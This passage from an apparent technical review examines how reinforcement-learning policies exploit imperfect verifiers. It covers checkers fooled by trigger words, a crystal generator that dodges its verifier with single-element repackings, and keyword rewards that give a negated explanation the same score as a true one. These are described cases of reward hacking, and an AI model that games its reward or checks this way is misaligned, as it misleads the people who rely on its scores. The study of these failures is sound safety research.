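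More optimisation makes this worse because β is in the denominator of an exponent, so halving it squares the multiplier. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, have the same optimum as one round at β/k. A second round at β = 0.1 would therefore take the trick from 53% to 98%. In that paper's experiments, restarting did less harm to the true reward than lowering β, which the formula can't explain. As the trick spreads, the judge's score keeps rising, so the training curve looks healthy.

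Random false positives don't build up like this, because no particular kind of bad answer gets more reward than the others. A true explanation that also scored 1 wouldn't displace the trick, because both would grow by the same factor and their ratio wouldn't change.

A check before training could also miss the trick, since a sample of 100 explanations from the untrained policy has a 13% chance of containing no example of it.

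### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues added such errors to real training runs. They used arithmetic problems, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so that an exact checker could track the models' true accuracy throughout. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. In each run, the checker used for training had one kind of error added.

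They named three outcomes. In a *delay*, true accuracy rises more slowly than it would with a perfect checker but ends up nearly as high. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it falls. The last two columns give the percentage of new problems each model solved on one attempt after training, up from 20.6% for Qwen and 16.2% for OLMo.

| Error added to the checker | Outcome | Qwen | OLMo |
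|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | Delay | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | Delay | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Delay | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Plateau | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Plateau | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapse | 0.6 | 2.0 |

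"Delay" is a generous word for OLMo's 80.0, which was still 13.5 points short at the end.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm, even in an extreme case where the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both models then got better at arithmetic.

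The tolerance for near misses caused a plateau because almost every answer was earning the reward by about step 50, and a group of answers with equal rewards provides no training signal. The two keywords had such different effects because the models mostly went on reasoning correctly after adding "Certainly", whereas with "python" they wrote code and then made up its output.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that answers containing a trigger would get from a perfect checker. They trained 51 more models, each with a different three-token phrase as its trigger. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau. Phrases with a negative one led to collapse if they were common, but died out harmlessly if they were rarer. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the initial answers, and the model trained with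 it ended up repeating its instructions, with an accuracy of 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9%, and that model reached 89%.

The KL formula wouldn't predict that last result, since both phrases always received the maximum reward. The formula describes the best possible policy under the reward, which a real training run may never reach. Perhaps the second model learned to add correctly before it discovered the phrase, so using the phrase could not increase its reward.

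The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted whether training would go astray. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let fewer wrong answers through but gave worse results, especially for OLMo. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so false credit for that word did not harm it, but it collapsed under all but the smallest tolerance for near misses. When "python" earned false credit only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it. The main pattern held for a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but all of these runs used one arithmetic task and errors that the researchers had planted.

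### Conflicting results on noisy rewards

Systematic false positives that occur naturally can be much less harmful. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 problems with about three original tests each, which accept certain wrong programs every time. A second run used around a hundred stricter tests per problem. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the resulting model was 0.20 points worse on held-out problems, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 steps.

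The likely reason is that each gap in the tests rewarded a particular wrong program on a particular problem. In the largest category of false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single habit to reinforce. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that noise does substantial harm. Earlier work had reported that training on entirely wrong reference answers was almost as good as training on right ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct. After those were removed, the trained model scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test than one trained on correct answers. With half the references wrong, algorithms designed to cope with noise did no better than ordinary GRPO. Human errors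 in a database-query dataset reduced performance by 5–12%.

Gupta and Joshi point out that these results are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues because the noise was different. The wrong reference answers in mathematics came from the model's own mistakes, so the checker rewarded errors the policy was already inclined to make. Explanations in biology carry a similar risk if the judge and the policy learned the same misconceptions from the same literature.

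Some results don't fit the 1 − a − b formula. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which flipping the rewards on 30% of questions made Llama-3.1-8B collapse, although the formula predicts only slower learning. In another experiment, purely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the same mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers still dispute why, and some suspect the model had already been trained on the test questions. A rising benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works, particularly since 44 of the 46 training studies in the review used a Qwen model.

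### What to ask of any proxy

To see whether the policy can find the proxy's errors, one can sample its answers before training and compare the proxy's scores with a better check. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem, and the results predicted well which problems would later give false credit (a rank correlation of 0.80). For explanations, a biologist could check the highest-scoring ones first, since a trick that earns full marks will be among them. The audit needs repeating during training, because the policy will start to produce answers that it rarely or never produced before.

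A verifier's errors are more dangerous when they repeat across prompts. A false database entry about AARS gives false credit only on prompts that involve AARS, but a judge that overrates fluent stress-response stories rewards them on every prompt, so each update strengthens the model's habit of producing them. A simulator might be wrong about one gene or, more dangerously, wrong in the same direction about most of them.

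A check outside the proxy can reveal its errors. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their programming tests with a weak language-model judge, the judge's scores kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. They saw the fall only because they were still running the real tests. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker for some of the training steps. Using it on one step in ten was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step, and even then the models mostly kept the trigger.

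Biologists can't run a laboratory experiment at every second training step, but they could silence AARS together with the stress sensor, do the same for a few dozen other genes, and keep the results out of training. If the judge's scores rose while the policy's explanations fitted those results no better, they would know to stop training.

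## Can a simulator stand in for the experiment?

A computer model of the experiment can answer a question every two or three seconds, which no laboratory can do. For rbio1, Istrate and colleagues at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose language model with three billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions like the one about AARS and ATAD2B. The rewards came from measured results in some runs and from a simulator in others.

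The simulator was a neural network with two layers and 64 hidden units, which is tiny by current standards. Given a pair of genes, it gave a probability p that silencing the first changes the second. The questions covered four human cell lines. The researchers fitted the network to measurements from three of them, had it predict the results in the fourth, and used those predictions as rewards. The policy could therefore practise on questions about HepG2, one of the four lines, without any HepG2 measurements, although the simulator depended on experiments in the other three.

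### How the simulator scores a "no"

With a measured result, the reward is the usual 1 or 0. The simulator's version is harder to pin down. The paper's equation sets the reward to p, whatever the policy answered. Taken literally, that would pay a "no" as much as a "yes", every answer in a group would score the same, and GRPO would learn nothing from the simulator. The pseudocode instead passes both p and the answer to a function that returns a number between 0 and 1, but Istrate and colleagues never define the function. The obvious candidate is

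$$r = \begin{cases} p & \text{if the policy answers yes,} \\ 1-p & \text{if it answers no.} \end{cases}$$

The results fit this reading. After training, the model answered "no" to about 90% of the pairs that showed no change, which it is unlikely to have learned from a reward given only for "yes" answers.

This reward is less gradual than it looks. Suppose the simulator gives a change a probability of only 51%, and three of the four answers in a group are "yes". The rewards are 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49, with a mean of 0.505 and a standard deviation of about 0.0087. The advantages are +0.58 for each "yes" and −1.73 for the "no", the same as if a laboratory had measured the change. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards, so the simulator's probability affects the advantages only through whether it is above or below 0.5.

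The cancellation isn't complete in practice, because the policy also gets up to 1 point for correct formatting and up to 1 for mentioning desired terms, such as gene names, in its reasoning. When the simulator scores "yes" and "no" almost equally, these extra points determine which response gets the higher reward. A "no" that names both genes would get 0.49 + 1 + 1 = 2.49, while a "yes" that names only one would get 0.51 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.01, so the policy would learn to name genes.

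### What the student learned

Istrate and colleagues tested the models on PerturbQA. Their main measure, F1, combines the share of real changes that a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. The table includes two outside systems. SUMMER is a pipeline that supplies a language model with retrieved facts and experimental data, and GEARS is a neural network built to predict the effects of perturbations.

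| Model | F1 | Real changes found | Unchanged pairs recognized | F1 with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on experiments | 0.750 | 83% | 94% | 0.786 |
| SUMMER | 0.695 | 63% | 97% | |
| Trained on the simulator | 0.669 | 81% | 90% | 0.714 |
| GEARS | 0.296 | 18% | 99.7% | |
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 0.231 | 53% | 52% | |

These figures imply that about 14% of the test pairs showed a change, so tossing a coin would give an F1 of about 0.22. The base model therefore did about as well as chance. Training on the simulator improved it a great deal, but also made it answer "yes" too readily. The same figures imply that about 57% of the simulator-trained model's "yes" answers were right, compared with 69% for the experiment-trained model and 78% for SUMMER.

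The comparison with experiments is somewhat unfair to the simulator because the experiment-trained model in the table was trained on measurements from all four cell lines, including the ones used for testing. In a separate comparison, withholding the tested line lowered such a model's F1 by about five points, most of the eight-point gap. With only a fifth of the training data, the two kinds of training gave similar results (0.588 for the simulator and 0.578 for experiments).

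The last column shows the effect of telling the model, at test time, to evaluate each step of the problem. With this instruction, the simulator-trained model outperformed SUMMER. The extra text evidently helped it reach the right answer, but the steps may still be false.

Istrate and colleagues don't report how the simulator itself scores on these questions. A policy that earned the maximum reward from the simulator would answer "yes" whenever p is above 0.5 and "no" otherwise, matching the simulator's own predictions. It would lose reward by giving a correct answer that contradicted them. If the simulator, a small network, has an F1 of about 0.67 on its own, then ten days of training copied its predictions into a far larger model. If it scores well below that, the language model's own knowledge must have corrected some of the simulator's mistakes, which would be a much more interesting result.

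Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* describes a version of the project that took its rewards from TranscriptFormer, a large model of gene activity. The training questions were about whether two genes are likely to be active together. The team recognized that inexact rewards might mislead the model being trained, so they compared it with several baseline language models, and it beat them. This is only weak reassurance, because a model trained with rewards from a mediocre simulator would also beat models without that training.

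Except in separate runs that used the Gene Ontology, these rewards don't test the explanation. The invented story in which the AARS enzyme sits on the ATAD2B gene would earn full marks for a "yes" and for naming both genes, even if the simulator were perfect. *PertMind* (2026) turns public perturbation experiments into training tasks, so its rewards rest on real measurements, but they too depend only on the final outcome, not on how the policy reached it.

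Two projects try to evaluate the reasoning behind an answer. *PertReason* (2026) introduces a benchmark that pairs each outcome with the regulatory pathways in that cell type. It reports that the benchmark exposes failures that outcome accuracy alone often misses. *DC-W2S* trains a second model to score each reasoning step, using plentiful but unreliable labels. Both need information about mechanisms, which a simulator that outputs one probability per gene pair can't supply.

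### Five ways to fool a physics model

rbio1's simulator gave the policy little room for tricks, because there are only two possible answers. A policy that can propose anything it likes has far more. Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, kept a careful record of what happened when they gave one a learned physics model as its verifier.

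The policy generates crystals, choosing each atom's element and position and the shape of the repeating cell. The verifier is UMA, a neural network that predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms. It first moves the atoms into a nearby arrangement of lower energy, then compares the crystal with the *hull*, the most stable combinations of known materials made of the same elements. If the crystal is above the hull, it could release energy by breaking up into those materials. Otherwise, no known combination of those materials is more stable.

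A public benchmark counts the crystals that are new, distinct from one another and *metastable*, meaning no more than 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the hull. Training raised the share that passed from 13.4% to 45.5% of 2,500 attempts. When the untrained model generated 47,795 crystals and the best 2,500 were kept, only 7.7% of those passed, though they were ranked by stability alone, which favors crystals that are already known. Training only the positions and cell shapes, and not the choice of elements, gave 9.8%. However, the whole gain was in crystals that are nearly stable. The benchmark counted 8 crystals as fully stable, new and distinct before training and 7 after.

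The researchers arrived at the reward behind that 45.5% after several others failed. An early version rewarded crystals whose atoms barely moved while settling. The policy produced crystals whose atoms stayed put but whose energies were implausible, because the distance an atom moves does not indicate energy. The researchers then switched to a reward based on energy.

They tried formation energy next, which measures how strongly the elements bind to one another. The policy collapsed onto fluorides, whose elements bind very strongly. The share of crystals containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%, and the share containing the rare metal ytterbium rose from 1% to 73%. But a strongly bound crystal is still unstable if its atoms could form something bound more strongly, and the median crystal from this run lay 1.08 eV per atom above the hull. So they based the reward on distance from the hull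 instead.

At first that reward had no limit, so a crystal earned more the further it fell below the hull. The policy drifted towards mixtures of lithium and oxygen that UMA wrongly placed far below the hull, in a region where the hull contained few competitors. To guard against this, a floor gave every crystal at or below the hull the same top score. The final version penalises crystals more than 0.1 eV per atom below the hull, because such a value is more likely to be an error in UMA than a discovery.

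With the floor in place and a leftover geometry term in the reward, the policy moved to compounds of oxygen and fluorine that also had few known competitors. The share containing fluorine rose from 12% to 60% despite a penalty for moving away from the original model. Withholding credit from any crystal with fewer than 12 known reference materials on or very near the hull stopped this shift.

### When the verifier abstains

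Prakash and colleagues withheld that credit by *abstention*. A crystal with too few references gets an advantage of zero, and the algorithm leaves it out when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. They reasoned that a verdict based on so few references is unreliable but not necessarily wrong, so it justifies neither reward nor punishment.

This created the next loophole. Suppose three crystals in a group have enough references and receive rewards of −0.2, −0.4 and −0.9, while the verifier abstains on a fourth. Their advantages are +1.02, +0.34, −1.36 and 0. The fourth crystal's advantage can never be below zero, so a policy that often produces bad crystals can avoid negative advantages by producing ones the verifier can't judge.

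The policy avoided the verifier's judgment by generating single elements. Magnesium, for example, has a familiar crystal structure, but its atoms can also pack in another regular pattern with nearly the same energy. The resulting crystal is close to the hull, and no entry in the database has the same packing, so the benchmark counts it as a new metastable material. During training, the share of crystals on which the verifier abstained rose from 19% to 58%, and nearly all of the increase came from single elements. The benchmark score reached 37.6%, but 53.5% of the crystals it counted were repackings of this kind.

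The last guard gives every single-element crystal a stability score of −1. The researchers also tried penalizing all crystals with too few references. The table's final column is calculated from the published percentages.

| Version | Benchmark yield | Crystals counted | Single elements among them | Crystals counted with 12 or more references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.4% | 336 | 7 | about 263 |
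| Abstention, no single-element guard | 37.6% | 939 | 502 | about 344 |
| Penalty for all sparse references | 33.6% | 841 | 1 | about 811 |
| Abstention with single-element guard | 45.5% | 1,138 | 4 | about 871 |

The run that nearly tripled the benchmark score was only modestly better than the untrained model on the measure in the last column. The blunt penalty did nearly as well as the final reward, but it makes the policy stop exploring poorly known areas, where some of the real discoveries may be.

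An audit of the untrained model could have missed this exploit. The researchers repeated the training with a second generator, pretrained on a larger collection of crystals, that at first had no single-element crystals among its successes. After training without the guard, it had 104 per 1,000 attempts. The frequency of single-element crystals depends on the generator as well as the reward. Chemeleon2, a rival system, has no guard against them, but its way of building crystals seldom produces them (1.0% of its successes). When Prakash and colleagues used Chemeleon2's reward with their own generator, which chooses elements directly, single-element crystals rose to between 4% and 8% of successes.

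A biological verifier might reasonably abstain when an explanation involves little-known genes. The policy can't change the two genes in the question, but it can choose the intermediates. It could explain AARS's effect on ATAD2B through an obscure protein that the verifier can't judge, instead of a well-studied stress sensor, on which the policy might be wrong.

### Checking the simulator against better physics

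A good benchmark score is not independent evidence, because the benchmark overlaps with the reward. Both include novelty and distinctness, and both use UMA, which is one of the benchmark's three energy models for judging stability. Training without the reward for novelty and distinctness still gave 39.3%, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on that overlap. To check the energies, Prakash and colleagues used density functional theory (DFT), which had not been part of any of their rewards. DFT is a slower method that calculates energies from the quantum mechanics of electrons.

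On crystals with enough references, DFT agreed with UMA about metastability in 63 of 67 cases, and the two energies differed by 0.016 eV per atom on average. The 67 crystals came from several stages of the project, and only 22 were from the final model. DFT and UMA agreed on 20 of those 22. If the 22 were a random sample, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. One of the agreements was a coincidence, since UMA put a cobalt–holmium crystal at 0.101 eV per atom, just over the threshold, and DFT put it far above, at 0.283. Still, the results make it unlikely that errors in UMA's energies account for most of the gain.

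DFT also agreed with UMA on 19 of 21 crystals with too few references, but this does little to establish whether those crystals are stable. Distance from the hull compares a crystal only with known competitors. If nobody has recorded the material a crystal would decay into, both methods will call the crystal stable, however accurate their energies are. This is a physical version of van Fraassen's bad lot, though here the remedy is at least clear, which is to calculate the missing competitors.

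### Does every simulator get exploited?

Drug design seems to offer a counterexample. A docking program estimates how tightly a molecule would bind to a pocket in a protein, and chemists often use its score as a reward. In *PMO-Dock*, Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) compared four optimization methods, one based on reinforcement learning, on 25 docking tasks. They inspected the molecules by hand and found no odd artifacts or chemically implausible structures.

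They report less reassuring results in their appendix, where they ran 1,335 of the highest-scoring molecules through PoseBusters, a program that checks whether a molecule's predicted position in the pocket is physically plausible. Of these, 55.7% passed every check, compared with 77.3% of 308 known ligands (molecules that experiments have shown to bind) docked the same way. Part of that gap may be due to an advantage for the known ligands, since each was docked into a protein structure that already fitted it. But the pass rate was lowest, at 42.9%, on the tasks that rewarded a molecule for binding one pocket more strongly than another, where an error in either score can raise the reward.

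A second docking program, AutoDock Vina, mostly gave high scores to the same molecules, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.97. Simonyan and colleagues conclude that the methods weren't merely exploiting quirks of QuickVina, the program that supplied the rewards. This conclusion is true but limited, because QuickVina is a faster relative of AutoDock Vina and the two will share many errors. The team also suggests using more advanced simulations to protect against reward hacking.

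So the two studies conflict less than they seem to. A molecule can look sensible to a chemist even when the docking program puts it in a physically impossible position. The docking tasks also involved much less optimization pressure, with at most 3,000 evaluations per run, compared with 48,000 crystals in a training run of the generator. They also required molecules to be drug-like and reasonably easy to make, which rules out many strange structures from the start.

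Models of cells have begun to serve as rewards in a similar way. In *CellFluxRL*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to generate microscope images of how cells would look after a drug treatment. The starting model sometimes drew a cell's nucleus outside the cell. The researchers scored its images on seven features, including whether the nucleus lies inside the cell, whether the cells have the right size and number, and whether a classifier trained on real images recognizes the type of drug. The weighted total of these scores rose from −2.44 to 0.46, and all seven improved.

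The trained model was judged mainly on the seven scores used to train it. Of two standard measures of how closely the images resemble real ones, one improved slightly (0.015 to 0.014) and the other worsened (20.4 to 24.0); lower is better for both. When the model was trained on the drug classifier alone, the classifier's average probability for the right drug type rose from 0.26 to 0.41, but the score for nucleus size fell from −2.21 to −3.32, so the images had become easier to classify but less like cells. Rewarding all seven features together prevented this failure, but it would not prevent similar failures in features that nobody thought to score.

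### How accurate are virtual cells?

DFT provides a fairly trustworthy check on predictions about crystals. *Virtual-cell models*, which predict how a cell responds to a perturbation, have no comparable check outside the laboratory, so their accuracy matters a lot. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine of these models, including three simple baselines, on conditions missing from their training data. The more complex models did not consistently beat simple linear ones.

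Whether a simulator can stand in for the experiment depends heavily on how we measure its accuracy. In one test on cells from unfamiliar donors, all nine models predicted changes in gene activity that correlated above 0.9 with the real ones. But the models' lists of the 50 genes that should change most had an overlap of only about 0.35 with the true list. A model can therefore predict the broad shift across thousands of genes and still be wrong about which genes change most. This matters for a question about AARS and ATAD2B, which concerns a single gene.

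rbio1's simulator had to predict results in a cell line it had never seen. Mao and colleagues found that this gets harder as the new line becomes less similar to the familiar ones. When they chose unusually different lines for the test, instead of random ones, the overlap in affected genes fell by 21% while the correlation fell by just 3%. Even the same cell line can cause trouble if another laboratory did the work. Six models that had learned from four datasets on K562 cells predicted the direction of change correctly only 57.4% of the time in a fifth K562 dataset. Adjusting the training data with the help of untreated cells raised this to between 61% and 63%.

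Some of these errors consistently go in one direction, which makes them more dangerous in a reward signal. On unfamiliar drugs, two models got the direction of change right about 81% of the time but predicted changes less than a third of the true size. A simulator with that fault would tend to miss real effects. If it supplied the rewards, a policy could earn them by answering "no" in all but the most obvious cases.

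Explanation also requires reasoning from an effect back to its cause. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which three models built to predict the effects of perturbations performed close to chance at identifying the cause of an observed change in an unfamiliar cell line. A simulator might therefore be tolerable for checking whether ATAD2B will change after a perturbation but useless for checking whether AARS caused an observed change.

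In *VCWorld*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) take a different approach that could in principle be used to reward the explanation itself. Their simulator combines databases of biological knowledge with a language model and outputs a step-by-step mechanism with each prediction. They report that the mechanisms are consistent with public biological evidence. They did not use the simulator as a reward, and a policy trained on it would learn from another language model's explanations, which are also hypotheses.

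A verifier could also use an ordinary simulator to run an experiment on which the rival explanations disagree, such as silencing AARS together with the stress sensor, and reward the explanation that predicted the result. But double perturbations are among the things current models predict worst. Mao and colleagues found that even when both perturbed genes had appeared in the training data, every model's list of the 50 most affected genes overlapped with the true list by less than 0.20. Among the genes that changed most, the models got the direction of change wrong 23% of the time, and 36% of the time when neither perturbed gene had appeared in the training data.

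## Can a biology knowledge base grade an explanation?

The simulators scored outcomes but mostly not the reasons a policy gave for them. A knowledge base can come closer to grading those reasons. It rarely records how silencing one gene, such as AARS, affects another, such as ATAD2B, but it does record what each gene does, and a verifier can compare those facts with an explanation.

The Gene Ontology describes genes under three headings: what the gene's product does at the molecular level, which larger process it contributes to, and where in the cell it works. For AARS, the entries record that the product attaches alanine to its carrier molecule, transfer RNA (tRNA), and works in the cytoplasm, outside the nucleus. A medical knowledge graph also covers diseases, drugs and symptoms. Its triples have forms such as (drug, may treat, disease). Several triples in a row make a path, and each link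 is a *hop*.

No database of this kind is complete. *Advancing Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs through Complex Logical Hypothesis Generation* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) treats a missing link as unknown rather than false, a convention called the *open-world assumption*. If no entry connects AARS to ATAD2B, biologists may have looked for a connection and found none, or nobody may have looked. The gaps are large, since most of the gene pairs in PerturbQA's test questions share no annotation. But a verifier has to return a number, and it usually gives an unrecorded claim no more credit than a false one.

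### Matching words from the Gene Ontology

In some runs of rbio1, Istrate and colleagues used the Gene Ontology as the verifier. The policy wrote a tagged passage g stating relevant facts about the genes. A program then looked up the recorded facts $f_1, f_2, \dots$ for that question and compared each one with g.

They tried three comparisons. One uses ROUGE, a family of text-overlap scores. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when either text has words that the other lacks.

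$$R_{\text{text}} = \sum_j \big[\text{ROUGE-1}(f_j, g) + \text{ROUGE-2}(f_j, g) + \text{ROUGE-L}(f_j, g)\big]$$

The keyword reward is the share of each fact's keywords that turn up in the passage. With K(·) for the set of keywords in a text:

$$R_{\text{keyword}} = \sum_j \frac{|K(f_j) \cap K(g)|}{|K(f_j)|}$$

The likelihood reward is the average log-probability that the policy π assigns to the $T_j$ tokens of each recorded fact:

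$$R_{\text{likelihood}} = \sum_j \frac{1}{T_j} \sum_{k=1}^{T_j} \log \pi(y_{j,k} \mid y_{j,1}, \dots, y_{j,k-1})$$

As printed, this last formula doesn't involve the policy's answer, so every answer in a group would get the same reward and GRPO couldn't use that reward to improve the policy. Presumably the researchers put the answer in front of the fact before computing the fact's probability.

To see what the keyword reward measures, suppose the knowledge base has only one entry on AARS, with six keywords: alanine, tRNA, ligase, aminoacylation, ATP and cytoplasm.

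| Passage | Keywords found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AARS is the ligase that joins alanine to tRNA in the cytoplasm, so losing it triggers a stress response that changes ATAD2B. | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| AARS is not the ligase that joins alanine to tRNA in the cytoplasm, so losing it cannot trigger a stress response that changes ATAD2B. | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Alanine, tRNA, ligase, aminoacylation, ATP, cytoplasm. | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

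Negating the whole explanation leaves its score unchanged, and a bare list of keywords scores higher than either version. The score also doesn't depend on the second half of each sentence, which is the only part meant to explain the change in ATAD2B.

Text overlap barely penalizes negation. If the recorded fact is "AARS attaches alanine to tRNA", a passage that repeats it exactly scores 3, and "AARS never attaches alanine to tRNA" scores 0.91 + 0.67 + 0.91, or about 2.48. The true paraphrase "AARS loads tRNA with alanine" scores only 0.60 + 0 + 0.40 = 1.00, so a policy would score higher by negating the fact in the database's wording than by stating it correctly in other words.

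Istrate and colleagues report that, on PerturbQA's yes-or-no questions, the model trained with the likelihood version found more of the real changes (true positives) than the untrained model but recognised fewer of the unchanged pairs (true negatives). Their pseudocode suggests why. The reward in these runs depends on the gene facts, the formatting and the mention of desired terms, and the program never checks the "yes" or "no". A policy that states the right facts therefore gets the same reward whether its answer is right or wrong. Nothing in the reward discourages it from answering "yes", and a paragraph of true statements about two genes may well make a connection between them look likely.

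### Rewarding a path through a medical graph

A reward can do more if the database also supplies the question. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) used a graph based on the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies. Their pipeline follows a path through the graph, and a language model turns it into a multiple-choice question about a patient. The path then serves as an answer key for the reasoning. They trained on 24,660 questions built from paths of one to three hops and tested on 3,675 questions built from paths of two to five hops.

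Their main model, Qwen3-14B, first learned to imitate worked answers to 19,660 of the questions. GRPO on the remaining 5,000 followed, with this reward:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \min(1.2\,c + 0.3\,b,\ 1.5)$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 0.1 for the right option and −1 for a wrong one. The coverage c is the share of the words in the path's entity names that appear in the model's reasoning, and b is 1 if at least two of those words appear and 0 otherwise. A further factor shrinks the path part of the reward when the text repeats itself. Without that factor, the totals are:

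| Answer | Correctness | Path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, names the whole path | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Wrong, names the whole path | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, names none of it | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong, names none of it | −1 | 0 | −1 |

So a wrong answer can earn a higher reward than a right one. (These totals use the formula in the paper's main text, but the pseudocode in its appendix uses a weighted sum of the two parts.) The size of the gap hardly matters, because Kansal and Jha sampled only two answers per question. In a group of two, GRPO's normalisation gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their rewards are. If the answers in the middle two rows of the table formed a group, the update would push the policy towards the wrong answer as strongly as if the gap were much larger.

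The loophole is narrow in practice. A right answer that mentions only two of ten path words earns 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 0.64, which is more than any wrong answer can get. Since the question usually names something on the path, most right answers will outscore every wrong one. A repetition penalty that removes more than about 27% of the path reward would also close the loophole.

More seriously, coverage counts entity names but ignores the relations between them. A model that claims a drug causes a disease gets the same credit as one that says the drug treats it. The published sample answers also go through the four options one at a time, so a model can get credit for path words in the correct option even while arguing against that option.

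The path may also be a poor explanation. One five-hop test question is about a 17-year-old with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who struggles to eat during chemotherapy. The right option warns that anabolic steroids could harm a pregnancy. The path printed with this question runs through brain tumours and hydroxycarbamide, a drug unrelated to the patient's case. The trained model answered correctly without mentioning either. This omission was sensible, but it would have lowered the model's score under the training reward.

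The model still did well on the tests. On four-hop questions, longer than any in training, it scored 7.5 points higher than a model trained only to imitate worked answers to the full training set. On five-hop questions it led by 11.1 points. Kansal and Jha conclude that the path reward taught the model to combine facts. But its accuracy was highest on the five-hop questions, at 89.3%, which suggests that the number of hops is a poor measure of difficulty, perhaps because longer paths leave more clues in the question. On the questions rated hardest, the model got 56.8% right, compared with 48.9% for imitation alone.

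Experiments with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, help to separate the graph's contribution from the rest:

| Reward used after imitation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.9% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Correctness only (1 or 0) | 79.5% |
| Correctness only (0.1 or −1) | 79.5% |
| Path and correctness (1 or 0) | 68.0% |
| Path and correctness (0.1 or −1) | 82.2% |
| All the rewards they tried | 55.2% |

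The path reward alone raised accuracy by more than eight points without checking the chosen option, so naming the right entities does help a model find the right answer. But simply checking the option did just as well. Adding the path reward to the better version of that check gained only 2.7 points, and adding it to the ordinary 1-or-0 check made accuracy much worse. Adding it also lowered accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points in all three comparisons that skipped the imitation stage. The case for the path reward therefore depends on the one combination out of five where adding it helped.

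Kansal and Jha rejected two other rewards. One measured how many words the model's reasoning shared with a worked answer by Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they found that it encouraged the model to imitate style. The other, meant to score the quality of thinking, gave half its weight to any reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% to words such as "first", "therefore" and "finally", and 20% to numbered lists. The model hacked this reward. Even a numbered list of nonsense could earn full marks if it used enough of those words.

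### Hypotheses that run as database queries

A verifier that matches words can't tell a claim from its negation. One remedy is to have the policy write its hypothesis in formal logic, as a query that a program can run on the graph. Gao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Logical Hypothesis Generation for Abductive Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, give the example of three diseases: lupus, antiphospholipid syndrome and Sjögren's syndrome. The task is to find a description that picks out these three, such as "autoimmune diseases treatable with hydroxychloroquine". If A is the set of entities that the query returns and O is the observed set, the usual score is the Jaccard index:

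$$J(A, O) = \frac{|A \cap O|}{|A \cup O|}$$

Suppose the graph lists five diseases treatable with hydroxychloroquine: the three observed ones, plus malaria and rheumatoid arthritis. The query "treatable with hydroxychloroquine" scores 3/5. Adding "and autoimmune" removes malaria and raises the score to 3/4. Negating the original query returns everything except the five diseases, so it scores zero.

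Bai and colleagues introduced this task with AbductiveKGR, a system that is trained first on example queries and then by reinforcement learning with the Jaccard index as the reward. On FB15k-237, a graph of general facts, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.565 to 0.666. But in five of six settings, the generated queries became less similar to the ones that had produced the observations.

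That needn't be a fault, because different queries can return the same entities. Gao, Bai and colleagues report that an observation has about 50 reasonable hypotheses on average in DBpedia50, a fairly small graph with 24,624 entities. The Jaccard index can't distinguish hypotheses that return the same set. Their system, CtrlHGen, lets the user narrow the choice by specifying an entity, a relation or the structure of the query, and rewards the policy for following that specification.

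CtrlHGen also softens the reward, since one small slip in a long query can make the Jaccard index collapse. It adds two more forgiving measures, the Dice coefficient and the overlap coefficient:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2|A \cap O|}{|A| + |O|}, \qquad \text{Overlap} = \frac{|A \cap O|}{\min(|A|, |O|)}$$

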